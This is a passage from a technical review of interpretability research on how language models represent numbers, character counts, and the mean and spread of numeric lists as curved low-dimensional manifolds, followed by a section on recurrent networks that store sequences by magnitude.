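of the variance. That is 8 out of 99, or about 8%, for the helix, so a good fit with so few functions is informative. Kantamneni and Tegmark made two further checks. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the model's answers. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20%, whereas the 100 separate functions would predict nothing about a number left out of the fit.

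Predicting held-out numbers is not always a sufficient check. There are only ten last digits, so nine functions (the cosines and sines of periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, plus the cosine of period 2) can assign any vector to each digit. Such a formula could predict 47 from 37 and 57, but this would show only that the activation depends on the last digit. The helix uses five of these nine functions. Adding the other two periods would make its claim about circles empty, even though the total number of functions would still be far below 99. The limit therefore has to apply to each part of the shape: a part that distinguishes *m* values must use clearly fewer than *m* − 1 functions. The same limit applies to the six-dimensional curve that represents character counts.

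When a feature has only a few values, comparing their true order with other possible orders can test for a ring. Jerpelea averaged the small transformer's activations for each of the eight steering directions and fitted a single cosine and sine to the averages. With the directions in their true order around the ring, the fit explained 38% of the variance. Two functions explain 2/7, or 29%, of the variance among eight points on average, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But Jerpelea also tried all 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, and the true order gave the best fit. In the control models, the true order ranked near the middle. The ring is therefore a real but minor part of how the transformer arranges the eight states.

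In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) treat each candidate shape as a linear image of a short list of functions. They score the shape by its average fit over all the linear maps their prior allows, instead of its best fit. Unnecessary functions lower the score because they spread the shape's probability over more possible data. The researchers accept a shape only if the data are at least about 150 times more probable under it than under a cubic polynomial.

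Kumar and colleagues applied this to the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. A helix with a single period came out best in only 2 of 1,457 comparisons. In 1,208 of them, the best was a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number, which adds two more functions. This refines the earlier result but does not refute it, because Kumar and colleagues read the activations at the equals sign instead of at the number, and their list did not include a helix with four periods.

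Their interventions also show that a shape can fit the activations well and still miss information the model uses. Removing the directions that a shape occupies (at most five) lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing every direction in which the activations varied reliably with the same quantity.

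## Character counts on a curve in six dimensions

A language model that tracks the number of characters in a line of text represents that count on a curve through several dimensions. The number helix also represents a single whole number in several dimensions, but it repeats every ten numbers, which suits arithmetic because last digits matter there. Last digits don't matter for judging how full a line is, and the reasons for using several dimensions are clearer here than for the helix. The case also shows how much the generalised hypothesis can accommodate, because the number of dimensions grows with the precision of the representation.

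### Counting to the end of the line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too, so it has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The input doesn't include this count, because the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each identified only by an arbitrary number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks.

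In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. For larger experiments, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability.

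When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve rather than lying along one direction. The curve looks like a helix in the first three principal components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. These six components hold 95% of the variance, whereas random vectors would need about 140 components to reach that share. A linear probe still predicts the count from the activations after layer 1 with an *R*² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about four characters if the data contain equal amounts of text at each width.

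The two results are compatible because a curve can bend through several dimensions while still moving steadily along one direction, so position along that direction roughly gives the count. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of five characters, so it was no more accurate than the linear probe. The extra dimensions therefore don't seem to make the count itself easier to read, at least at this early stage, and any use they have must be for something else.

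### Does the model use the curve?

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the curve's leading components from the activations in one early layer. This made Haiku much worse at predicting the next token when that token was a line break, and made little difference otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

The ablation shows that line breaking depends on these dimensions, but not that a position on the curve stands for a particular count. For that they intervened on the 42-character line. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for some other count *c*:

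$$h^* = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. They tested only one prompt, but the averages come from many unrelated texts and so were not fitted to it.

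Gurnee and colleagues found that some heads involved in counting normally attend to the previous line break, but also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to source code. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mainly strings that appear in code. The more a string drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a new one.

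### Why one dimension is too few

The model uses the count by comparing it with the width of the line. Tokens that end a line have a curve of their own, which represents the width of the line they ended. An attention head can then compare the current position with an earlier line break by computing a score

$$s = h_{\text{now}}^\top B\, h_{\text{earlier}}$$

where *B* is a matrix of learned weights. The head copies more information from positions with higher scores.

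Suppose the model stored the current count *i* and the line width *k* along single directions, as $iu$ and $ku'$. The score would then be proportional to the product $ik$. It would rise steadily as the line filled up, with nothing to mark the point where *i* gets close to *k*. Now suppose that both are points on a circle with *n* positions, and that *B* rotates the circle by δ positions. The score becomes

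$$s = \cos\frac{2\pi(k - i - \delta)}{n}$$

which is highest when exactly δ characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work like this. In the ordinary activation space, the probe vectors for count *i* and width *k* are most similar when *i* = *k*, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) of only about 0.25. Applying one such head's matrices to the vectors raises the maximum similarity to close to 1 and shifts it to where *i* is slightly smaller than *k*. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

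A single head of this kind gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku uses several with different offsets, and Gurnee and colleagues say they correctly predicted the others after finding the first. The heads' outputs add up to another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining, and two components capture 92% of its variance. This curve fits in fewer dimensions because it covers a much smaller range of numbers.

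A straight line also separates neighbouring counts poorly. Transformers rescale their activation vectors, so a model can't gain much precision by making the vectors for large counts longer. The table compares four ways to represent 150 counts when no vector can be longer than 1.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the origin | 1 | 0.007 |
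| One circle | 2 | 0.04 |
| Three circles of equal size, on which the counts go round once, twice and three times | 6 | 0.09 |
| A separate dimension for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

The last code separates neighbours best, but it uses 150 dimensions to represent one number. It also makes 41 no more similar to 42 than to 140, so a small counting error would have the same effect as a large one. Haiku's estimate is typically off by a few characters, so a code that gives only nearby counts similar representations suits it better.

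Building such a curve takes several attention heads. The output of one head is a weighted average of its inputs passed through a matrix, so it can't be much more curved than the inputs. In Haiku's first layer, each counting head's output lies nearly along a line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five of these heads together predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

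### Ripples

On the curve in Haiku, unlike on a plain circle or helix, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they get further apart, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and show with a toy circle that it follows from compressing a code into few dimensions.

The construction starts with 150 unit vectors arranged in a ring, so that there are no ends to treat separately. Each vector should be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, which is easy in 150 dimensions. Keeping only the five dimensions that best preserve the similarities makes the circle ripple, and the similarity between two vectors then oscillates with their distance along the circle.

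Fourier analysis explains why. Let $f(j)$ be the desired similarity between two counts that are *j* steps apart. Because the arrangement looks the same from every point on the ring, we can write *f* as a sum of cosines with coefficients that are never negative:

$$f(j) = c_0 + c_1\cos\frac{2\pi j}{n} + c_2\cos\frac{4\pi j}{n} + \dots$$

The cosine of a difference is the dot product of two points on a circle, since $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$. So each term after the first corresponds to a circle, and as in the month embeddings, the values go round the first circle once, the second twice, and so on. The vector for count *k* lists its position on all of them:

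$$v_k = \left(\sqrt{c_0},\ \sqrt{c_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{n},\ \sqrt{c_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{n},\ \sqrt{c_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{n},\ \sqrt{c_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi k}{n},\ \dots\right)$$

Five dimensions have room for the constant and the first two circles. If the desired peak is very narrow, the leading dimensions matter almost equally, and after rescaling the vectors to length one their similarity is close to

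$$\frac{1 + 2\cos x + 2\cos 2x}{5}, \qquad x = \frac{2\pi j}{n}$$

For 150 counts this gives:

| Steps apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With *d* dimensions, counting the constant, the similarity first reaches zero at a distance of *n*/*d* steps, which is 30 here. To make the peak half as wide, the network needs twice as many dimensions. It can't use fewer dimensions by keeping only the fast circles, because the slow ones are needed to separate distant counts. For example, a circle on which the counts go round 50 times puts neighbours 120 degrees apart, but it also puts 42 and 45 at the same point.

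Ripples also appear without any Fourier construction. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let them settle. The points formed a rippled loop. Shortening the range of attraction or adding a dimension made the loop curve more sharply.

Haiku's curve is only approximately a Fourier code, because its ends don't meet and it represents large counts more coarsely than small ones. Still, Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peak gets narrower and the side bands get stronger, so the model seems to refine its estimate over these layers.

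The Fourier code also lets an attention head slide the whole curve along itself with a single matrix. To move every count forward by δ, the matrix rotates the first circle by some angle, the second by twice that angle and the third by three times it. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most tightly curved arrangements, including the one from their simulation, don't allow this.

### What length along the curve measures

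Modell and colleagues reached a similar view from a more general starting point. They argue that a weighted sum can compute more functions of a value when the values lie on a bent curve, which applies directly to character counts. A detector for lines of 35 to 55 characters has to rise and then fall as the count grows, and no weighted sum can do that if the counts lie on a straight line.

They also ask what distance on such a curve means. Suppose that for two nearby values of a feature, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance *d* between the values, through some smooth decreasing function $g(d^2)$ with $g(0) = 1$. For vectors *v* and *v′* of length one, we then have

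$$\lVert v - v' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step in the value therefore moves the representation by $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the step's size, anywhere on the curve. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between values, however much the curve bends, as Modell and colleagues prove. A sharper similarity peak makes $g$ fall faster and the curve longer, so the curve needs more room to keep its distant parts apart.

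They tested this on colours, dates and years. For dates in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, the estimated length along the curve between two dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in nearly perfect order but unevenly spaced. The fit improved to 0.99 when they measured years by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

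The result for dates is more convincing than the one for years. Any curve that doesn't cross itself will pass this test if we define distance as length along the curve, so passing means little unless we have an independent reason for choosing that distance. For dates, the calendar provides that reason. For years, a logarithmic scale is plausible because recent years probably need finer distinctions, but they introduced it after the simpler measure had failed. Their examples did not include character counts, but Haiku represents large counts more coarsely, which suggests that character counts would also need a logarithmic or similar scale.

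### How much "six-dimensional" rules out

If the character count is one feature, the curve contradicts the one-dimensional claim. The curve's bending alone does not count against the generalised hypothesis, but it is less clear how informative that hypothesis still is about a case like this.

The averages for nearby character counts, such as 41 and 42, are similar, so the 150 averages are effectively far fewer distinct points. This makes six dimensions less impressive than it looks next to the 149 that the averages could fill. The similarities between activation vectors, together with their lengths, completely determine how much variance each principal component holds. If similarity extends over a range of roughly 20 characters, any code with the same similarities will need about as many dimensions as this curve, whatever its shape. Gurnee and colleagues could also rebuild the curve closely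 from only ten dictionary vectors, so a good approximation needs at most ten dimensions. Reducing ten dimensions to six is a much weaker result than reducing 149 to six.

If Haiku's code were twice as sharp, the formula for ripples suggests that it would need about twelve dimensions. If it separated every count sharply from the next, it would need nearly 150, and the claim that the counts lie in a linear subspace would then be true of any 150 vectors. The hypothesis doesn't fail at any particular number of dimensions, but it constrains the span less and less as the code gets more precise. Researchers who report the span dimension of a curve should therefore also report how many values the network can distinguish.

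Under the hypothesis, the count's contribution would still add to those of other features, even at 149 dimensions. The intervention on the aluminum prompt partly supports this, because a shift computed from other texts had the expected effect. Haiku's final decision about whether to break the line gives a little more support. Late in the model, the curves for characters remaining and for the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If their vectors add, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues drew such a boundary using sums of the two sets of averages, and it separated line breaks from other tokens in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. However, they computed the sums themselves instead of measuring the activations for each combination, so they assumed addition more than they tested it.

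Addition also may not hold exactly. Three dictionary features respond to roughly the same range of counts, but one responds more strongly on long lines and another responds more strongly when the count is close to the end of the line. A direct test would check whether the step from a count of 20 to a count of 40 is the same vector on lines 60 and 120 characters wide.

They propose that position along the curve represents the count and distance from the origin represents the model's confidence in it. This would satisfy Olah's condition on scaling, an advantage over a straight line, where length has to represent the count itself. But the intervention replaced one average with another without varying length separately, so the proposal remains an interpretation.

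### One curve or ten features

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through individual features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which they had trained with a dictionary of ten million features. Ten of these respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at once. As the line gets longer, one fades while the next grows stronger, and their sum moves along the curve with slight kinks near each feature's vector.

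They regard the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of the same object. A matrix acts on a point of the curve exactly as it acts on the sum of feature vectors that makes up that point, so both descriptions give the same result at every linear step in the model. They prefer the curve where it is available because it is simpler. It lets them explain what an attention head does as a rotation, instead of as a table of interactions between all the count features and all the width features.

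Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat the single directions as more fundamental. They start from the one-dimensional version of the linearity hypothesis, call its features "atomic", and argue that curves can arise purely from which features are active together. They tested this with a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on one of Google's text-embedding models. They took twelve features related to months and recorded their strengths, but not their directions, for each of the 366 dates. The principal components of these strengths showed the same kind of structure as those of the original embeddings. They found the same with eight colour features and 374 colours.

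A curve on its own is no evidence against atomic features, because single directions can combine to form one. For example, ten orthogonal directions could be arranged in a ring, with each count activating two neighbouring ones with strengths cos φ and sin φ, where φ goes from 0 to 90 degrees between one feature and the next. The activation vector would then always have length one and trace an unbroken curve.

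In this example, any two counts that share no active feature are equally dissimilar, so similarity falls and then stays low. On Haiku's curve, similarity rises again, both in the average activations and in the dictionary vectors. Overlapping directions can produce this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as interference from superposition. But if the ten directions overlap in this way, they are not nearly orthogonal, and the one-dimensional superposition hypothesis requires them to be.

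Peng and colleagues think directions overlap because a dictionary that is too small, or that allows too few active features, learns mixtures of atoms. The overlap should then disappear when these limits are raised. In their experiments on features for words that begin with certain letters, the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features and could use twice as many at once.

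The evidence from Haiku on this point is mixed. Dictionaries of three different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. Peng and colleagues would expect this, since about 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. It is also evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary will cut a curve into ever smaller pieces. However, the count directions still overlapped at all three sizes. Peng and colleagues could reply that the limit on active features was too strict, as they suspect of an earlier set of Anthropic's autoencoders. But a strict limit wouldn't explain why the average activations, which don't depend on a dictionary, show the same pattern.

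Their strongest theoretical result doesn't apply well to counts either. The result is that an atomic description is the only efficient one, in the sense that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active features for some inputs. But this assumes that every combination of features, up to some maximum number at a time, can occur. A line can't contain 20 and 100 characters at once, so most combinations of count features never occur. The curve describes this restriction, which a list of ten separate features leaves out.

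Points between the count's features also have meanings of their own, which doesn't seem to be true of points between the days on the weekday circle. A count of 50, for example, lies between the features whose ranges centre on 45 and 55, and is as ordinary an input as 45 or 55. The coordinated rotation of the whole curve is also easier to explain if the count is one feature. The single-curve reading therefore seems better supported for Haiku, although it has benefited from a detailed study of this particular task. Peng and colleagues tested their theory only on embedding models, and name the internal activations of language models as a next step.

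Two experiments would help decide the matter. Researchers could train a new dictionary on Haiku's activations, allowing many more features to be active at once, and check whether the count directions become nearly orthogonal. They could also move an activation along the curve in small steps and measure the output after a nonlinear layer. If the model treats the count as ten separate features, the output should change in about ten jumps, much as it does between the days of the week when researchers steer in an early layer. If the count lies on a single smooth curve, the output should change evenly, apart from the gradual loss of precision at large counts.

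Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers would have to replicate this result in open models, where evidence is still limited. Michaud and colleagues found that predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of about 400 distinguishable skills in the smallest Pythia model, so even a model with 70 million parameters can learn the task. Adam Yedidia showed in 2023 that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a rippled helix, but these vectors represent positions in tokens, not characters. Gurnee and colleagues have published graphs of the features involved in one line-break prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. These graphs show which features influence the prediction, but to replicate the result, researchers would also have to find the curve, measure how many dimensions it spans and intervene on it.

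## Mean and spread, two quantities that may not add

The generalised hypothesis allows a feature to curve through several dimensions as long as it adds to the other features. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this condition on the mean and standard deviation that a language model infers from a list of numbers in its prompt, and found that the two do not add. This challenges the hypothesis more seriously than curvature does, but the result depends on describing the numbers by their mean and standard deviation, and there is good reason to expect that pair not to add.

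### Learning a distribution from a list of numbers

The prompts were lists of hundreds of numbers, written like "533,460,689,432,501". Sarfati and colleagues drew the numbers from a normal distribution, rounded them, and set any below 0 to 0 and any above 999 to 999. They mainly used Llama 3.2, which has a single token for each number in this range, so its next-token probabilities directly give its predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution.

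They recorded the activation vector at each comma, where the model predicts the next number. To study the mean, they varied it from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. To study the spread, they kept the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. In a PCA of layer 14, each set of activations lay along a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly at right angles. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

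The model also revises the two quantities at different speeds. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean followed quickly, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. Averaging the whole list would still give a mean of about 390 after 300 new numbers, so the model is not keeping a simple running average.

### A probe direction that turns

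At every layer, Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the nine means apart. It was right 87% of the time at layer 0 and 99% at layer 15, compared with 11% for guessing. (Uncertainty is readable too: *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that small probes can recover both a model's numerical prediction and its uncertainty before it writes any digits.)

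The classifier has one weight vector per mean, and these vectors turn gradually as the mean changes, so neighbouring means have more similar vectors than distant ones. A separate probe, trained to tell 300 from 350, also did worse on pairs further from those values. Sarfati and colleagues took this as a sign of curvature, which limits how well any single direction can represent the mean.

The turning is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks, because they left the constant term out of their probes. Suppose a network stores the values *z* = 1, 2 and 3 on a perfectly straight line, as (1, *z*). A classifier without a constant can tell them apart with the weights

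$$w_z = \left(-\tfrac{z^2}{2},\ z\right)$$

which are (−0.5, 1), (−2, 2) and (−4.5, 3). Each vector gives the highest score to its own value, yet the first and last point about 30 degrees apart. They turn because the first coordinate has to do the job of the missing constant. The failure to transfer is ambiguous as well. A threshold halfway between 300 and 350 has both 350 and 400 on the same side, so a probe with a fixed threshold would fail on that pair even if the means lay on a straight line. The average activations themselves are better evidence for the curve.

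An independent reproduction from May 2026, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, also found that the probe vectors turn smoothly. It could not match the published accuracy of estimating one probe vector from its neighbours, even with the original code. The number of dimensions the probe vectors seemed to occupy depended on the algorithm used to train them.

### Adding the two curves

To test whether mean and spread add, Sarfati and colleagues proceeded as follows:

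1. They chose an anchor, such as a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.
2. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for different means, all with a standard deviation of 100.
3. They fitted a second curve through the averages for different standard deviations, all with a mean of 500.
4. For any new combination, they started at the anchor and added the shift along the first curve to the shift along the second.
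5. They compared the result with the true average for prompts that had that mean and standard deviation.

The miss is the true average minus the prediction. It equals *D* from the addition test, with the anchor as one of the four combinations.

The predicted points clearly missed the true averages, but Sarfati and colleagues show this only in a plot, without measuring the miss, so it is hard to say how badly addition fails. In the reproduction, the predictions were close near the anchor and got worse towards the corners of the grid, where both quantities are far from their anchor values. This is hard to explain by noise alone, which would not normally grow so steadily with distance. But it is weak evidence about the kind of interaction, because the prediction is correct by construction along both curves, and almost any smooth interaction grows with distance from them.

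The numbers in the prompts may explain part of the miss. With a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 200, about 7% of the numbers would be above 999 and so become 999. With a mean of 500, only about 0.6% would. Moving the mean therefore changes the shape of the data noticeably only when the spread is wide. Repeating the test with standard deviations below about 80 would remove this problem.

### Steering in a straight line or along the curve

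Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the mean that the model predicts without changing the spread. They took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half of the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. If the means lay on a straight line, this should have produced a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread was much larger than 100. When they moved the activations along the fitted curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

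They found a similar contrast with probe vectors. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 distorted the distribution. Steering along a path that followed the probe vectors as they gradually turned kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. The reproduction confirmed both contrasts.

The reason the straight line fails is less obvious than it seems. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) analyses activations that a model turns directly into probabilities. Halfway along a straight line between two such activations, the model favours outputs that are likely at both endpoints. Halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", for example, an image model favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. For two exact bell curves with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the same rule gives an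 exact bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Llama rescales its activations before it computes probabilities, but if the two endpoints are about equally long, the rescaling should make the curve narrower, not wider.

One possible explanation is that the model's distributions have flatter tails than true bell curves. If no number's logit can be more than 4 below the peak, the halfway point would give roughly equal probabilities to every number from 200 to 800. The curvature would then come partly from the logits of very unlikely numbers, which hardly affect the model's predictions at either end.

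Goodfire's *Manifold steering*, a summary by the interpretability company where Sarfati and colleagues work, also reports an advantage for curved paths with months, letters, ages and a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. None of this directly tests addition, because a straight line cuts across a curved path whether or not the curve adds to other features. A steering test of addition would compute the shift that moves the mean from 300 to 500 at a standard deviation of 100, apply it to activations with a standard deviation of 50, and check whether the standard deviation stays at 50.

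### What a failure of addition threatens

If the representations of mean and spread don't add, that contradicts the generalised hypothesis for this pair, even if each curve on its own fits in very few dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found that a small transformer represented its beliefs about five separate processes as a sum, but mean and spread are not separate in the same way, because both shape the prediction for a single number.

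A defender of the hypothesis could count the pair as one feature with two values. The definition of irreducibility by Engels and colleagues may require this, because the pair does not split into mean and spread if the two do not add. The hypothesis would still hold but be less useful. If nine means and nine standard deviations add, researchers can predict all 81 combinations from 17 averages; otherwise they have to measure the combinations themselves. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) describes the same benefit in networks that generate images. Additive networks could produce reasonable images of combinations missing from their training data, and additivity was crucial to this.

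Treating the pair as one feature also makes the weights harder to interpret. If many other pairs interact in the same way, the features would have to grow, and calling an activation a sum of features would explain less.

### Would another pair add?

If the activation can't be written as a function of *μ* plus a function of *σ*, transforming each variable separately won't help. Replacing *σ* with its square or logarithm, for example, fails because any function of log *σ* is still a function of *σ*. An additive description would need at least one new variable that depends on both *μ* and *σ*, just as ownership in Othello depends on both a disc's colour and whose turn it is.

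For example, a network might represent a range of plausible numbers by its lower bound, *L* = *μ* − *σ*, and its upper bound, *U* = *μ* + *σ*. Suppose it stores them as

$$h = (L^2,\ U^2)$$

In units of 100, the anchor and three other combinations are:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | *L* | *U* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | (16, 36) |
| Higher mean | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 | (25, 49) |
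| Wider spread | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | (9, 49) |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | (16, 64) |

The higher mean shifts the activation by (9, 13) and the wider spread shifts it by (−7, 13). Adding both shifts to the anchor gives (18, 62), but the true activation is (16, 64). The difference comes from the product of mean and spread in $(\mu-\sigma)^2 = \mu^2 - 2\mu\sigma + \sigma^2$.

The same code that fails the addition test for mean and spread passes it for the bounds. Lowering *L* from 4 to 3 gives (9, 36), and raising *U* from 6 to 7 gives (16, 49). Adding these two shifts to the anchor gives (9, 49), which is the activation for *L* = 3 and *U* = 7. If the network stored *L* and *U* themselves rather than their squares, mean and spread would add as well, because each bound is a sum or difference of the two.

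Sarfati and colleagues do not rule out a repair of this kind. They tested only mean and standard deviation, and they write that other decompositions "might be possible". They mention one, a sum of polytopes (shapes with flat sides), but did not test it.

There is a more principled candidate than the bounds. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a number *x* under a normal distribution is

$$\log p(x) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{x^2}{2}$$

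A language model computes the logit of each number as a weighted sum of its rescaled last-layer activation. If its predictions are exactly normal, the part of this activation that determines the logits must be a constant vector plus one vector times $\mu/\sigma^2$ and another times $1/\sigma^2$. The effects of these two quantities add, but the effects of mean and standard deviation cannot, because the effect of changing the mean depends on the standard deviation. Raising the mean from 5 to 6 increases $\mu/\sigma^2$ by 1 when the standard deviation is 1, but by only a quarter when it is 2. Mean and standard deviation would therefore fail the additivity test in the last layer even if the code were completely linear.

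This can't be the full explanation, because under such a code the nine means would lie on a straight line and straight-line steering would keep the spread at 100, whereas the real activations curve. The formula also doesn't cover earlier layers. The pair $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ is still worth testing, but probes offer little help in choosing between pairs. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, trained small transformers on normally distributed numbers and used linear probes to recover the mean and the precision, $1/\sigma^2$. They argue that a good predictor should represent whatever summary of the data is sufficient for predicting the next number. But mean and standard deviation, the two bounds, and $\mu/\sigma^2$ with $1/\sigma^2$ all determine the same distribution, so all three pairs are equally sufficient.

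A search for a better pair of variables could also succeed trivially. If activations varied in only two dimensions, the two coordinates would always be such a pair, because they add by definition. In three or more dimensions, most curved sheets have no pair of variables that add, so finding one would be meaningful, especially if it also predicted combinations left out of the search.

The bounds would be easy to test. Four sets of prompts could pair lower bounds of 300 and 400 with upper bounds of 500 and 700, which gives means of 400, 500, 450 and 550 and standard deviations of 100, 200, 50 and 150. If the bounds are the right variables, *D* for these four averages should be no larger than expected from noise.

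## Sequences stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

Probes can read the mean and the spread of a list of numbers from a language model's activations, even though the two do not seem to add. Conversely, some small recurrent networks store a sequence as a sum of its items, but a weighted sum of the activations cannot read the items separately. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) called these codes onion representations in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, and presented them as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. They contradict some versions of the hypothesis, but not the claim that activations are sums of features.

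### Two digits in one number

Suppose a network has to remember two digits but can store only one number. It can store 3 and 7 as 3.7, using the rule

$$h = d_1 + 0.1\,d_2$$

Rounding down gives the first digit. To get the second, we subtract the first and multiply by 10:

$$d_2 = 10\,(h - \lfloor h \rfloor)$$

where $\lfloor h \rfloor$ is *h* rounded down. As *h* goes from 0 to 9.9, the second digit climbs from 0 to 9, drops back to 0 and climbs again, ten times in all, so its graph is a sawtooth. A weighted sum of a single number is just $wh + c$, which is a straight line and can't follow the teeth. Over all 100 pairs of digits, the best straight line explains 99% of the variance in the first digit and 1% of the variance in the second. A threshold does hardly better. If we only want to know whether the second digit is at least 5, the best threshold on *h* is right for 55 of the 100 pairs,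 and guessing would be right for 50.

Yet the two digits' contributions to *h* add exactly. Changing the second digit from 7 to 2 lowers *h* by 0.5 whatever the first digit is, so *D* in the addition test is always zero. The earlier code *a* + *b* for two yes-or-no features also passed that test, but no readout could recover *a* from it because it lost information. A nonlinear readout can recover both digits exactly from *h*.

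### Three hypotheses about a small network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector of fixed length that it updates after each token. Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state as follows:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $z_t$, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 overwrites its entry of the state, and a gate near 0 leaves it almost unchanged.

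They trained GRUs on a million sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to repeat the sequence, receiving its own previous output as input at each step. All information about the sequence had to pass through the state at the end of the input. Networks with 48 and 64 entries in the state repeated 95% and 97% of the test sequences without error, and larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

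The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the GRU's state. To test this, a trained GRU was run on two sequences, and part of one state was copied into the other. If the hypothesis is right, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the state for "b 4 a 1" into the state for "X d Y c" should make the network output "b d a c". The subspaces need not line up with the entries of the state, so a rotation of the state was trained, with each rotated dimension assigned to at most one position, while the GRU's weights stayed fixed.

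The second hypothesis was that the subspaces store pairs of neighbouring tokens. After outputting "d", a network that has stored "b d", "d a" and "a c" can find the pair that starts with "d" and output "a" next. The networks would need a further mechanism for sequences in which "d" occurs twice. Most tokens belong to two pairs, so changing a token usually means copying two subspaces.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network of size 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different times, and each closing gate froze its part of the state. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, as if the network wrote each new token at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues therefore tried to replace the token at position *j* with

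$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

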